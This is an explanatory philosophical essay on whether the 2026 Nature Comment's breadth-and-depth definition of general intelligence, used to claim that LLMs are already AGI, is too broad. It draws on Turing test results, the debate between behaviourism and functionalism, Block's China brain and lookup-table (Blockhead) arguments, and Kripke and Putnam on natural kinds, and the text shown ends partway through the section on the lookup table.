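# Is the definition of general intelligence used to say that AGI has arrived too broad?

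## What was claimed in 2026, and on what definition?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, which means competence across many kinds of mental work, of the sort people have, rather than skill at one task such as chess or translation. People disagree about exactly what that requires. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term spread among computer scientists who thought their field had become too narrow. For years, most people who used it meant a future machine. More recently, some researchers have argued that large language models (LLMs), such as those that run ChatGPT and Claude, are already AGI. An LLM is a neural network that its developers first train to predict text and then usually train further on feedback and problem-solving.

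*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature in February 2026, argues that it does. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on machine learning, philosophy and policy. Their article is a Comment, a short opinion piece that is not peer-reviewed. It is five pages long, which partly explains why several philosophers found its replies to objections hasty.

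Chen told Erika Johnson, who wrote the University of California's account of the work, that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." This conditional compares a model with one person at a time, not with humanity as a whole or with the best human in every field. Someone who thinks that general intelligence is a myth, in people as much as in machines, could accept it without accepting that LLMs have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that people do have it. In a passage that Kenny Easwaran quoted in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they call the opposite view coherent and philosophically interesting, but they set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. With their assumption, the conditional implies that AGI exists.

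### Breadth and depth

The Nature Comment starts from what it calls a common informal definition: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do." This definition doesn't specify how many tasks make up "almost all", which tasks count as cognitive, or which human sets the standard. It also covers only what the system can do, not how it does it, which has led to the charge that the definition is too broad and includes even a lookup table, a stored list of ready-made answers.

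The rest of the argument is more careful. Chen and colleagues work from real and imagined cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", instead of stipulating a definition. A commenter quoted that phrase under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), another thread in which philosophers argued over the piece. The method depends on paradigm cases, which are examples that everyone in a discussion accepts as falling under a concept. People can agree that an oak is a tree and a daisy is not, and learn a good deal about trees from that agreement, without a rule that decides whether a banana plant is a tree. Human beings are the clear case of general intelligence, while a pocket calculator clearly lacks it "despite superhuman ability at calculations", as Daily Nous quotes the Comment. There is no "bright line" between them, and any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

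Chen and colleagues draw a two-part definition from these cases. Breadth is ability across several domains, and Johnson lists mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. Depth is strong performance within those domains. A calculator has great depth in one domain but no breadth, while a tourist's phrasebook covers many subjects superficially. General intelligence requires sufficient breadth and sufficient depth. Chen and colleagues give no numerical threshold and use the clear cases to fix how much is sufficient.

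This argument depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Humans and pocket calculators are useful cases because almost nobody disputes how to classify them. There is no such agreement about an oracle that answers every question correctly, but only when asked. A reader who hesitates to call the oracle intelligent may have a narrower concept of intelligence than Chen and colleagues, and the example cannot show that this concept is wrong. Using the imagined cases is therefore closer to deciding how broad the concept is than to giving evidence about it.

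Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, found something "shifty" in the way the Comment characterises intelligence. He pointed out that the Comment defines AGI by the tasks that humans can do, but accuses opponents of anthropocentric bias when they insist on some of those tasks. This objection applies directly to the informal definition. It applies less to breadth and depth, where human beings serve as an example of general intelligence rather than as a checklist. Even there, the comparison with humans remains to some extent. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply on a philosophy blog, highlights the phrase "core cognitive abilities at levels comparable to human-level general intelligence", which requires somebody to judge which abilities are core.

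### What general intelligence does not require

Chen and colleagues devote much of the Comment to four things that people tend to demand of AGI but that, in their view, general intelligence does not need.

On this definition, general intelligence does not require perfection. Specialists have gaps in their own subjects, and people misremember, reason badly and fall for illusions, so hallucination (sometimes stating falsehoods with confidence) does not by itself disqualify a model. General intelligence also does not require universality, since no individual can do every cognitive task and other species have capacities that humans lack. Johnson reports the example of an octopus, which controls its eight arms independently. Similarity to humans is not required either, because the human brain is only one form that a cognitive architecture can take, and neither is superintelligence, meaning abilities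 that exceed those of people.

Chen thinks that the last of these causes much of the disagreement, because the debate "often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence." *Turing cycles* observes that people often use the two terms interchangeably, and that the term AGI evokes the androids of science fiction even when an author has separated the two ideas. Some readers who reject the claim that AGI has arrived may therefore be rejecting a stronger claim about superintelligence.

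One argument supports dropping three of the four requirements: perfection, universality and superintelligence. People have general intelligence, and no person is perfect, able to do everything or superintelligent, so general intelligence cannot require any of these. The argument does not work for similarity to humans, because every human is similar to humans. To drop that requirement, Chen and colleagues need either a non-human case, such as their aliens, or a general view of what intelligence is. Critics object most strongly to this step. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, wrote on Daily Nous that we credit others with intelligence when we have reason to think they produce their behaviour in ways appropriately similar to ours, and that the same outputs alone would not be enough.

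Even if general intelligence doesn't require perfection, breadth and depth may not be enough for it. A definition can correctly reject some proposed requirements and still omit a necessary one.

### Three levels of evidence

Chen and colleagues reject a single decisive test for whether a system has enough breadth and depth, and propose what Johnson calls a cascade of increasingly demanding evidence. At the Turing-test level, a system shows basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it performs at gold-medal standard in olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading LLMs have reached the first two levels. They do not require the third, since hardly any humans reach it and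 nobody concludes that the rest lack general intelligence.

Their argument depends on a comparison with people. When we judge the intelligence of other humans, they write, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". We rely on accumulating evidence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. They want machines judged the same way, and add that "we credit individual people with general intelligence on the basis of much weaker evidence."

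Maudlin identified this kind of reasoning as inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. A doctor reasons this way when she concludes from a rash and a fever that a child has measles. The inference is only as good as the comparison with rival explanations. For LLMs, the best-known rival is that they are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding. If that were so, they should fail on truly new problems, so success on such problems is evidence against it. Maudlin accepts the form of the inference but disputes its result, because he thinks the comparison must also take into account what we know about where the LLMs' behaviour came from.

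Laid out in order, the argument has this shape:

1. Individual human beings have general intelligence.
2. What they have consists in sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities, and not in perfection, universality, a human way of working or superhuman skill.
3. People rightly infer general intelligence in one another from behaviour, without looking inside.
4. Current LLMs provide behavioural evidence of the same kind, and often stronger evidence than we ask of a person.
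5. So current LLMs have general intelligence.

Some critics dispute the claim about the models' behaviour, saying that the models still fail at ordinary tasks. A critic who thinks the definition is too broad can accept everything the models do and still deny that it amounts to intelligence.

For this reason, the models' progress since February 2026 matters less to the dispute than one might expect. They have kept improving, and some of what they now do bears on the superhuman level. Already that month, a reader of Leiter Reports pointed to a new paper on AI-assisted solutions to a few of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, and remarked that the solutions leaned towards known techniques. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* lists correct solutions to open mathematical problems among the successes behind what it calls exaggerated rumours of AGI. It does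 not dispute the solutions, but argues that the step from such performance to general intelligence rests on a confusion, and more performance would not remove that confusion.

### Turing's game and the 2025 study

The Turing-test level is named after the British mathematician Alan Turing. In 1950 he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he found the words "machine" and "think" too unclear. He adapted a party game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. In the version that became standard, the interrogator talks by text with a human and a machine, and both claim to be the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably identify the human.

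The significance of passing Turing's test depends on how one reads Turing. On a modest reading, people who cannot tell the machine from the human have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. Easwaran, writing on Daily Nous, finds it natural to take a stronger view, that intelligence consists in producing behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances. He associates this view with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. He also notes that Turing's paper hardly uses the word "intelligence" after its title, and he doubts that Turing would have shared the assumption about general intelligence that Chen and colleagues ascribe to him.

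The Comment cites a recent attempt to run the game properly, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). (This is Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist, not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment.) The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), came out in May 2026. The study tested four systems on two groups of people, 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had a split screen, with a person on one side and a machine on the other, and could talk to both for up to five minutes before choosing which was the person.

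Jones and Bergen tested two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with two different prompts. The minimal prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some useful context. The "persona" prompt also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included an older model, GPT-4o, with the minimal prompt, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators judged each machine to be the human across the 1,023 games; guessing would produce 50%.

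| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person nearly three times in four. Jones and Bergen got a similar but weaker result when they repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute conversations. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games, compared with 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA.

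This result is less impressive as evidence of intelligence than the headline figure. GPT-4.5 had the same underlying abilities under both prompts, but its win rate fell from 73% to 36% when it wasn't told what sort of person to play. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness's ignorance was one of the better clues that the witness was human. Jones and Bergen reject the idea that simple tricks explain the whole result, since in a head-to-head game the machine has to seem more human than a real person. But they suggest that the test measures humanlikeness and not intelligence directly, and Bergen said much the same in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

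The Comment says that general intelligence need not resemble the human kind, so its use of a test of resemblance to humans is awkward. One possible reply is that it uses the test only for the lowest level of evidence. That seems right, but it means the Comment's case depends mostly on evidence at the expert level.

### Behaviour as evidence and behaviour as definition

Patrick Lin wrote on Daily Nous that, "on a quick look", the argument seems to depend on behaviourism, which he called a huge liability. Behaviourism is the view that having a mental property consists only in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways, whatever goes on inside. For a behaviourist, believing that it is about to rain means being disposed to do things like take an umbrella, bring in the washing and say "yes" when someone asks about rain. If this is true of intelligence, a system that behaves intelligently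 in every possible circumstance is intelligent.

Its main successor in the philosophy of mind is functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other inner states, whatever the system is made of. Functionalists take pain, for example, to be the state that injury causes, that produces distress and a wish for relief, and that leads, together with other beliefs and desires, to wincing or calling the doctor. A silicon system could in principle have such a state. But because the definition includes how inner states are connected, two systems with identical behaviour could have different mental states.

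In the Comment, Chen and colleagues treat intelligence as a functional property, in the sense that a system built quite unlike a brain could have it, and they detect it only through behaviour. Feser (2026), in the hostile reply *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, separates the metaphysical question of what it would be for AI to have intelligence from the epistemological question of how we could determine that it does. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash does not think that measles is a rash. Chen and colleagues can likewise take behaviour as a sign of intelligence without holding that intelligence is nothing more than behaviour, so Lin's charge does not follow from their method alone.

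It is not baseless either. If behaviour is only a sign, we need some account of what it is a sign of, and "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" can be read in two ways. An ability might be an inner capacity that explains the right answers, or it might be just the fact that the system reliably gives them. The Comment is ambiguous in the same way about world models, the inner representations of their surroundings that critics say LLMs lack. According to the passage that Ali Hasan quoted on Daily Nous, having one "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". A functionalist will want to know what inside the system makes those predictions.

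Evidence of that inner kind exists. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes a functionalist case for thinking in LLMs, drawing on research by Gurnee and colleagues into the workings of advanced models. They reported that the models handle routine grammar and association locally but send complex, multi-step problems through a shared internal workspace, whose contents researchers can partly decode. *Against Coercion* concludes only that nobody can dismiss thinking in LLMs without argument, and grants that how closely it resembles human thought is still unknown. This matters for the definition because the evidence comes from looking inside the models, which Chen and colleagues say we do not do when we judge one another.

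An earlier version of the claim relied more openly on tests. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues had already reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), they based this on novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. In 2023 the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford went further. Their *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared that year's models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its limits. They counted five kinds of generality: in topics, in tasks, in modalities such as text and images, in languages, and in "instructability", the ability to learn a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. They wanted a scorecard with many dimensions, whereas Chen and colleagues give a yes or no, but both groups saw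 a real break between narrow and general systems. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim to information tasks that a person can pose and answer in natural language, with measurable results.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also considered the objection that a system must both pass the test and work in a certain way. They called this objection prescriptive and rejected it, arguing that passing ought to be sufficient and that if a bad system can pass, "the test should be amended." That is a reasonable way to design tests, but critics who think the definition too broad will answer that a harder test still measures only the system's answers, and they object to how it produces them.

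## What makes a definition of intelligence too broad?

A definition is too broad when it applies to things that lack the property it defines. "Furniture for sitting on" is too broad as a definition of a chair because it also fits sofas, which nobody thinks are chairs. Critics of the Nature Comment most want its definition to exclude LLMs, but they can't use LLMs as a counterexample because people disagree about whether LLMs are intelligent. The critics have to instead find a fault in the wording or describe another system that fits the definition and that everyone agrees is not intelligent.

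The definition could also be too broad for what AGI has historically meant, or too broad for intelligence itself. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply in Nature by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, makes the first charge. It argues that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that the Comment quietly weakens this meaning. *Turing cycles* makes a related complaint, that the Comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. The second charge is more serious. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, which *Rumors* cites as the classic one, is about achieving goals across a broad range of environments. It also defines intelligence by success, so returning to it might set a higher standard but would not specify how a system has to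 succeed.

Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, argues that the definition is too broad as an account of intelligence itself. His first two objections are to the informal definition, under which AGI can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do."

### Is "cognitive task" circular?

Feser first objects that this definition is circular. A cognitive task is presumably one that requires cognition, and cognition is what we wanted to understand when we asked about intelligence.

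Whether the definition is circular depends on what "cognitive task" means. If it means a task that the system does by thinking, the definition is circular and doesn't help, because nobody can show that an LLM does cognitive tasks without first showing that it thinks. If it means a task that people do by thinking, such as long division, the definition is not circular, because we can check whether a machine does the task without knowing whether it thinks. But the definition then looks too broad, because a machine can succeed at such a task without thinking, as a pocket calculator does with long division.

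A circular definition can still be useful, though. Someone who already accepts that machines can think, and wants to know when their thinking counts as *general*, learns from the definition that it has to cover nearly the whole range of human thinking. For that reader, "cognitive" is a familiar word that helps to explain a less familiar one. Feser doubts that machines think at all, so for him the definition assumes the part that needed explaining.

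A list of domains might remove the circularity. Chen and colleagues' breadth-and-depth definition already includes a short list, the five domains that Johnson names. Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) go much further in *A Definition of AGI*. They start from human beings as the only existing example of general intelligence and divide that intelligence into broad abilities, such as general knowledge and mathematics, and many narrow ones, such as induction, associative memory and spatial scanning. They then test machines on each.

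A list like this does make the definition not circular, because a person with no concept of intelligence could run the tests and report a result. But choosing what goes on the list requires that concept. Spatial scanning is on it and digestion is not because the people who chose the items already thought that only the first involves intelligence. This seems harmless, since doctors also needed a rough idea of illness before they could list symptoms, and their lists were still useful.

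Different lists give different answers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the AI systems of 2025 could solve only about half of their often simple tests, and concluded that those systems lacked many core abilities. A few months later, Chen and colleagues found the breadth and depth of the leading models sufficient for general intelligence. The models had improved in between, but hardly enough to explain the gap, which arose because the two groups required different things. A longer list also doesn't answer Feser's second objection, because it is still a list of things to get right.

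### Gold and fool's gold

The second objection compares the definition to defining gold as a yellow metal. Gold is yellow and it is a metal, but the definition can't tell gold from anything else with the same look. In the same way, Feser argues, a definition that lists what intelligent beings can typically do cannot tell intelligence from a good imitation of it. (He has his own account of what the essence of intelligence is, but the objection doesn't depend on it.)

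Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a real example of the same problem. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons went on to sort pictures they had never seen. Marcus and his co-authors treat this as a warning that such success doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning. Herrnstein and Loveland, however, saw the same behaviour as evidence of a concept, and called their paper "Complex visual concept in the pigeon". People can therefore agree on what the pigeons did and still disagree about whether it only looked like intelligence.

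One answer to Feser is that he asks too much of a definition. People bought and sold gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and they could find it well enough by looking for a heavy yellow metal that doesn't tarnish. A definition of intelligence can likewise identify what we are talking about and leave the hard cases to investigation. This may even be better, because a definition that excluded LLMs at once by requiring a rational soul, or admitted them at once by requiring only good answers, wouldn't persuade anyone who didn't already agree.

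This defends the definition well, but it is a weaker defence of how the Comment uses it. Someone who uses "yellow metal" to find samples still has to test them before announcing that they are gold. Chen and colleagues treat sufficient breadth and depth of ability as all there is to general intelligence, so once a system has both, there is nothing further to test. If those abilities are inner capacities, an imitation would lack them, but good answers would be only evidence of them, since something else might have produced the answers. If an ability is instead just reliable success, Feser's comparison fully applies.

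One weakness of the comparison is that anyone can tell fool's gold from gold, because fool's gold is brittle and weighs about a quarter as much for its size. An anonymous reader of Feser's blog asked whether there is any specific behaviour that requires intelligence and that computers will therefore never show. If there is, we can look for it. If there isn't, no test of what a system does could expose imitation intelligence. The distinction could still be meaningful, since the difference could lie inside the system. But the gold example is appealing partly because gold is easy to test, and nobody has an equivalent test for intelligence.

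### Too liberal or too chauvinist

Adding requirements to a definition of intelligence that is too broad can make it too narrow. Ned Block described this problem for theories of mind in "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), which criticized functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role. Block called a theory of mind too *liberal*, or too broad, if it finds minds where there are none, and *chauvinist* if it denies minds to beings that have them because those beings are unlike us.

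In his best-known example, Block supposes that functionalists are right that your mind amounts to a very long set of instructions. Each instruction specifies what output the system should produce, and what state it should move to, when it receives a certain input in a certain state. Block then imagines that the government of China recruits a billion people to carry out these instructions for an hour. Each person has a two-way radio and one simple job, such as sending a particular signal when a particular input arrives in a particular state. Satellites display the current state to everyone. The radios connect the population to an artificial body, which behaves as you would. None of the people needs to know what the body is doing.

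For that hour, the population has the same functional organisation as you, so functionalism implies that it has your mental states, including any toothache. Block thought this very doubtful. He saw no good reason to think that the population as a whole has a mind in addition to those of its members, and he doubted most of all that such a mind would feel anything.

This example is more convincing about feelings than about intelligence. It is hard to believe that a country has a toothache, but easier to believe that a country organised this way solved a problem, since the steps of the solution really were carried out over the radios. Functionalists also point out that no single neuron understands anything, and that a brain would seem just as unlikely to understand anything if we could walk around inside it. So Block's population doesn't refute the Comment's definition. His account of what happens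 when people try to repair a definition that is too liberal is still relevant to the dispute about AGI.

Hilary Putnam had already proposed that nothing that feels pain can have parts that could feel pain by themselves. He wanted to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain, and his rule also excludes Block's population. But Block asks us to imagine tiny beings who fly ships the size of elementary particles, in formations that behave just like ordinary matter. You move to their part of the universe, eat the local food, and after some years your whole body consists of these ships. You would presumably go on thinking and feeling as before. Yet Putnam's rule implies that you would no longer have a mind, because you would have parts that could feel pain by themselves.

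Block found the same problem in how functionalists describe inputs and outputs. Descriptions in human terms, such as light on the retina or movements of the arms, exclude creatures with different bodies, while abstract descriptions, such as patterns of signals, include almost anything complicated enough. Block imagined a rich man manipulating Bolivia's economy until its flows of money matched the pattern of a person's mind. He doubted that any description could be specific enough to exclude the economy and general enough to include creatures with unfamiliar bodies.

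The informal definition of AGI is both too liberal and chauvinist. Maudlin said on Daily Nous that it would include a lookup table. In the same thread, Daniel Story observed that it would exclude a disembodied alien that talked to us by radio, because the alien can't control its movements as humans can. Chen and colleagues want to include the alien, so they say that motor skills are separate from general intelligence. This is reasonable, but it means that a good conversation by radio is enough to qualify, and a lookup table could manage that too.

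The definitions that critics propose instead risk being too narrow. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* suggests that intelligence might be an inner state involving "an impulse to produce and resolve doubt", and adds that readers may describe it differently. This condition might exclude LLMs, but it might also exclude an alien that weighed evidence well without ever feeling doubt. The AI researcher Pei Wang has defined intelligence in terms of systems that have to operate with insufficient knowledge and resources, which would rule out anything with every answer stored in advance. Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, admire this definition but think that success at tasks should count for a little more, partly because we give it more weight when we call animals and human experts intelligent.

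Block's dilemma is a reason to check whether each change to a definition makes it too narrow or too broad, not a proof that no definition can work. A condition added to exclude the lookup table might also exclude an intelligent alien, and dropping a condition to include the alien might also include systems that aren't intelligent.

### The defence from clear cases and vague edges

In response to complaints about their definition, Chen and colleagues say they never meant it to settle on its own whether something is generally intelligent. As quoted on Daily Nous, they say "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries." They compare general intelligence with life and health. Biologists argue about whether viruses are alive, but a horse clearly is. Nobody can say at what point a tired person becomes ill, but a person with pneumonia clearly is.

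The Comment is right that a concept can be vague and still be useful. Nobody knows how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, but some men are clearly bald. So the Comment's definition isn't flawed just because it gives no number for "sufficient" breadth.

But vagueness and breadth are different faults. Suppose someone defines life as taking in material, growing and spreading. Fire does all three, so it meets the definition, though it is clearly not alive. Replying that life is a vague concept and that viruses are hard to classify wouldn't help, because fire isn't a hard case. Critics say the same about the lookup table. They claim that it has no intelligence at all, however many subjects it covers and however good its answers are, rather than that it falls just below some threshold missing from the Comment. The defence from vagueness therefore doesn't answer their objection.

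The definition also leaves open what counts as "sufficient". Humans are supposed to set the standard, but people differ enormously. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that they vary by individual, culture, age, education and access to tools, and concludes that "human-level" names "a sociological comparison" and not a criterion. That conclusion is too strong if it means that the comparison is worthless. Saying that a horse is bigger than a dog is useful even though dogs vary in size. But the variation matters in borderline cases, where the answer depends on which humans we compare with.

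One alternative to deciding whether a system is AGI is to rate how general it is. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 to rate AI systems on performance (depth) and generality (breadth), but allowed only two values for generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 and proposed five. A system at their fourth level can work in most domains of human cognitive tasks, and one at the fifth can do the full range of human tasks in all of them. A system that can do "almost all" cognitive tasks falls somewhere between the two. People could agree on a model's level without agreeing on whether to call it AGI. However, the scale would not make the definition of intelligence any narrower, since a lookup table could be at level five.

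The comparison with health raises a different problem for the Comment, because health is partly a matter of values. A doctor can measure blood pressure, but calling a reading healthy also implies that it is good for the patient. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that definitions of AGI involve similar choices about values, which people often present as purely technical. If so, whether a system has "sufficient" breadth depends partly on which abilities we care about, and more testing won't settle that. This fits the claim that there is no bright line better than it fits the Comment's subtitle, "The evidence is clear".

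Chen and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the charge that their definition is too broad. Johnson's article for their university quotes all four and restates the definition, but doesn't discuss the charge. When Michael Kates asked on Daily Nous whether anyone thinks a calculator is intelligent, someone using the name "The original commentary" replied by quoting the Comment's sentence about pocket calculators. That sentence shows that the definition excludes calculators, but not that it excludes everything it should.

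### Two ways for examples to fix a concept

If we accept that human beings are clear examples of general intelligence, we still need a way to judge whether a new case, such as an LLM, is one too. Philosophers have given two quite different accounts of how this works.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for a feature that all games share and found none. Some have winners, some need skill, and some need other players, but the card game patience is played alone. He called the overlapping similarities between games family resemblance, because relatives are alike in the same way, as when one child has the father's nose and another has his walk. We learn the word "game" from examples and extend it to things that are similar enough, and we can draw an exact boundary if we need one for some purpose.

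A commenter on Leiter Reports compared the word "intelligence" to the word "game". He imagined aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock, which is a form of play but involves no strategy or choices. He thought that "game" had worked well enough until something so unfamiliar turned up, and that arguing over whether the word applies would now be pointless. Another commenter more cautiously described intelligence as a "cluster concept", one that depends on a group of features without requiring all of them.

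If intelligence has no single essential feature, critics can't use their simplest argument, that LLMs lack something essential to it. But this also weakens Chen and colleagues' case, because examples of intelligence don't settle how similar to people an LLM must be. LLMs resemble people in some ways, such as conversation and mathematics, and differ in others, such as having no childhood. Calling them intelligent would then be partly a decision to extend the word, and a reasonable person could decide otherwise.

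The second account comes from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who developed it in the 1970s for natural kinds, such as gold, water and tigers. On this account, we point to some samples and use the word for whatever has the same hidden nature. Outward features help us find samples, but they don't decide what the word applies to. Kripke rejected Kant's view that "gold is a yellow metal" is true simply because of what we mean by gold. We might discover that gold only looks yellow because of a trick of the light, and it would still be gold. What makes it gold is having atomic number 79, and this was so even before anyone had heard of atoms. Putnam imagined a distant planet where the rivers are filled with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. He argued that it isn't water, even if nobody living in 1750 could have told the difference.

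This account may well favour the critics. If human beings are the samples, then general intelligence is whatever in us makes our behaviour possible. Good conversation and good proofs are outward features, like the yellow colour. An LLM could have every such feature and still lack general intelligence, and we would have to look inside both people and machines to find out. Maudlin's requirement on Daily Nous, that others work in ways similar to ours, comes close to this view. So the Comment's method of starting from human beings as a clear case leads to its conclusion only if breadth and depth are what the human cases have in common, which the critics deny.

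This account gives them only limited support, though. Nobody yet knows the hidden nature of human intelligence, just as nobody in 1700 knew the hidden nature of gold. Someone in 1700 could say that a strange yellow lump hadn't been shown to be gold, but not that it had been shown to be something else. On this account, we should say for now that we don't know whether LLMs have general intelligence.

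We also have to decide what sort of nature to look for. A person's neurons carry out computations that give the person certain general capacities. If intelligence depends on neurons, no silicon alien could be intelligent, but even Maudlin thinks one could be. If it depends on the computations, an LLM might share enough of them to count. Sometimes the things we call by one name have no single nature. Putnam's example was jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. We call crows, octopuses and people intelligent even though their brains are very different, so intelligence may have no single nature either.

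Some categories depend on what things do, whatever is inside them. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, and nobody calls an aeroplane's flight an imitation. A commenter on Leiter Reports compared the claim about LLMs to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, noting that its path matches a bird's, and announcing "we achieved flight". The projectile isn't flying, because it can't stay up, turn and land as a bird can. A definition of flight has to exclude it by saying something about how a thing keeps going, though it needn't mention feathers. A definition of intelligence would need to do something similar.

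### Five cases

The table applies the definition's requirement of "sufficient breadth and depth" to five cases, using the domains that Johnson lists.

| Case | Breadth | Depth | Does it have general intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | One domain | Superhuman | No |
| Chess program | One domain | Superhuman | No, by the same reasoning |
| Ape | Several domains, few of those on the list | Considerable in some | The definition doesn't settle it |
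| Five-year-old child | Most domains, at a simple level | Low by adult standards | Presumably yes, but it isn't clear why |
| LLM | All the domains on the list | Expert in many | Yes, if giving good answers is an ability |

The definition excludes the calculator and the chess program, and nobody disputes that result. But it excludes them only because they lack breadth, and it doesn't address whether a chess program thinks about chess.

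Apes are a harder case because their breadth depends on which domains we count. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, fish for termites with sticks and keep track of who is allied with whom, but they do no science and almost no mathematics. They have a fair amount of breadth if we count the domains that matter to apes. If we count only those on a list of human abilities, they do badly, and a machine that has never had to find food does much better. The Comment says that intelligence need not resemble ours, which suggests counting the domains that matter to apes, but its list suggests counting human abilities.

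The five-year-old is the hardest case. She is human, and humans are the clear case of general intelligence. Yet Johnson says that the lowest level of evidence includes basic literacy, and many five-year-olds can't read. She certainly can't win an olympiad medal. Chen and colleagues can reply, surely rightly, that these levels are only evidence, and that a child can have general intelligence before she can show it in these ways. But that leaves open what she has. Most people would point to how she learns, or how she copes with things that nobody has explained to her, and neither of these is breadth or depth of present ability. If instead she counts simply because she is human, then the term applies to her because she belongs to a kind, as it does for Kripke and Putnam.

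It is clear whether the machines that nobody was arguing about meet the definition. For the LLM, the disputed case, the answer depends on how we read "ability". The LLM clearly meets the definition on one reading, but there is no firm answer on the other.

Calculators and chess programs lack breadth, but breadth is easy to add. A designer could put a calculator, a chess program, a translation program and several hundred other specialised devices into one box, with a switch that sends each question to the right device. The box would have great breadth and depth, but most people would still hesitate to say that it has general intelligence, because it is only a collection of narrow machines. Chen and colleagues could object that the box is inflexible, since it would fail on a problem that needed two devices to cooperate, and Chen did speak to Johnson of "flexible, general competence". But that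 kind of flexibility concerns how a system's abilities work together, which is a further requirement beyond having enough of them. And if the designer added a device for every combination of problems that anybody could pose, the box would stop failing, although none of its parts would have become more intelligent.

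## Would a giant lookup table count as intelligent?

If the designer of that box kept adding to it until it held a ready-made answer to everything anyone could ask, it would be a giant lookup table. The computer scientist John McCarthy mentioned a machine like this in passing in 1956. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used one that philosophers often call Blockhead to argue that behaving intelligently is not enough for being intelligent. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. Maudlin's objection to the Nature Comment is essentially Block's.

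### The definition that Block attacked

Block wanted to refute the best behaviourist definition of intelligence he could find, so he began by improving the simplest one, on which being intelligent means passing Turing's test. That definition makes the test infallible, so an intelligent machine could never fail it through bad luck. He changed it so that an intelligent system is one *disposed* to pass, since a system can have a disposition and still fail on some occasion.

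The definition still relies on human judges, who can be too strict or too easily fooled. A judge might reject an intelligent machine because of its mechanical style. Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA worked mostly by spotting key words such as "father", yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge and required only that the system's replies be *sensible*. He doubted that anyone could define "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence, but he let the behaviourists use the word for the sake of argument.

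His last change was to define conversational intelligence as a capacity instead of a disposition. A paralysed person can't answer questions and a clever prisoner may pretend to be stupid, but both still have the capacity to answer well. The improved definition is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". That phrase matters because it covers all the questions an interrogator might have asked but didn't.

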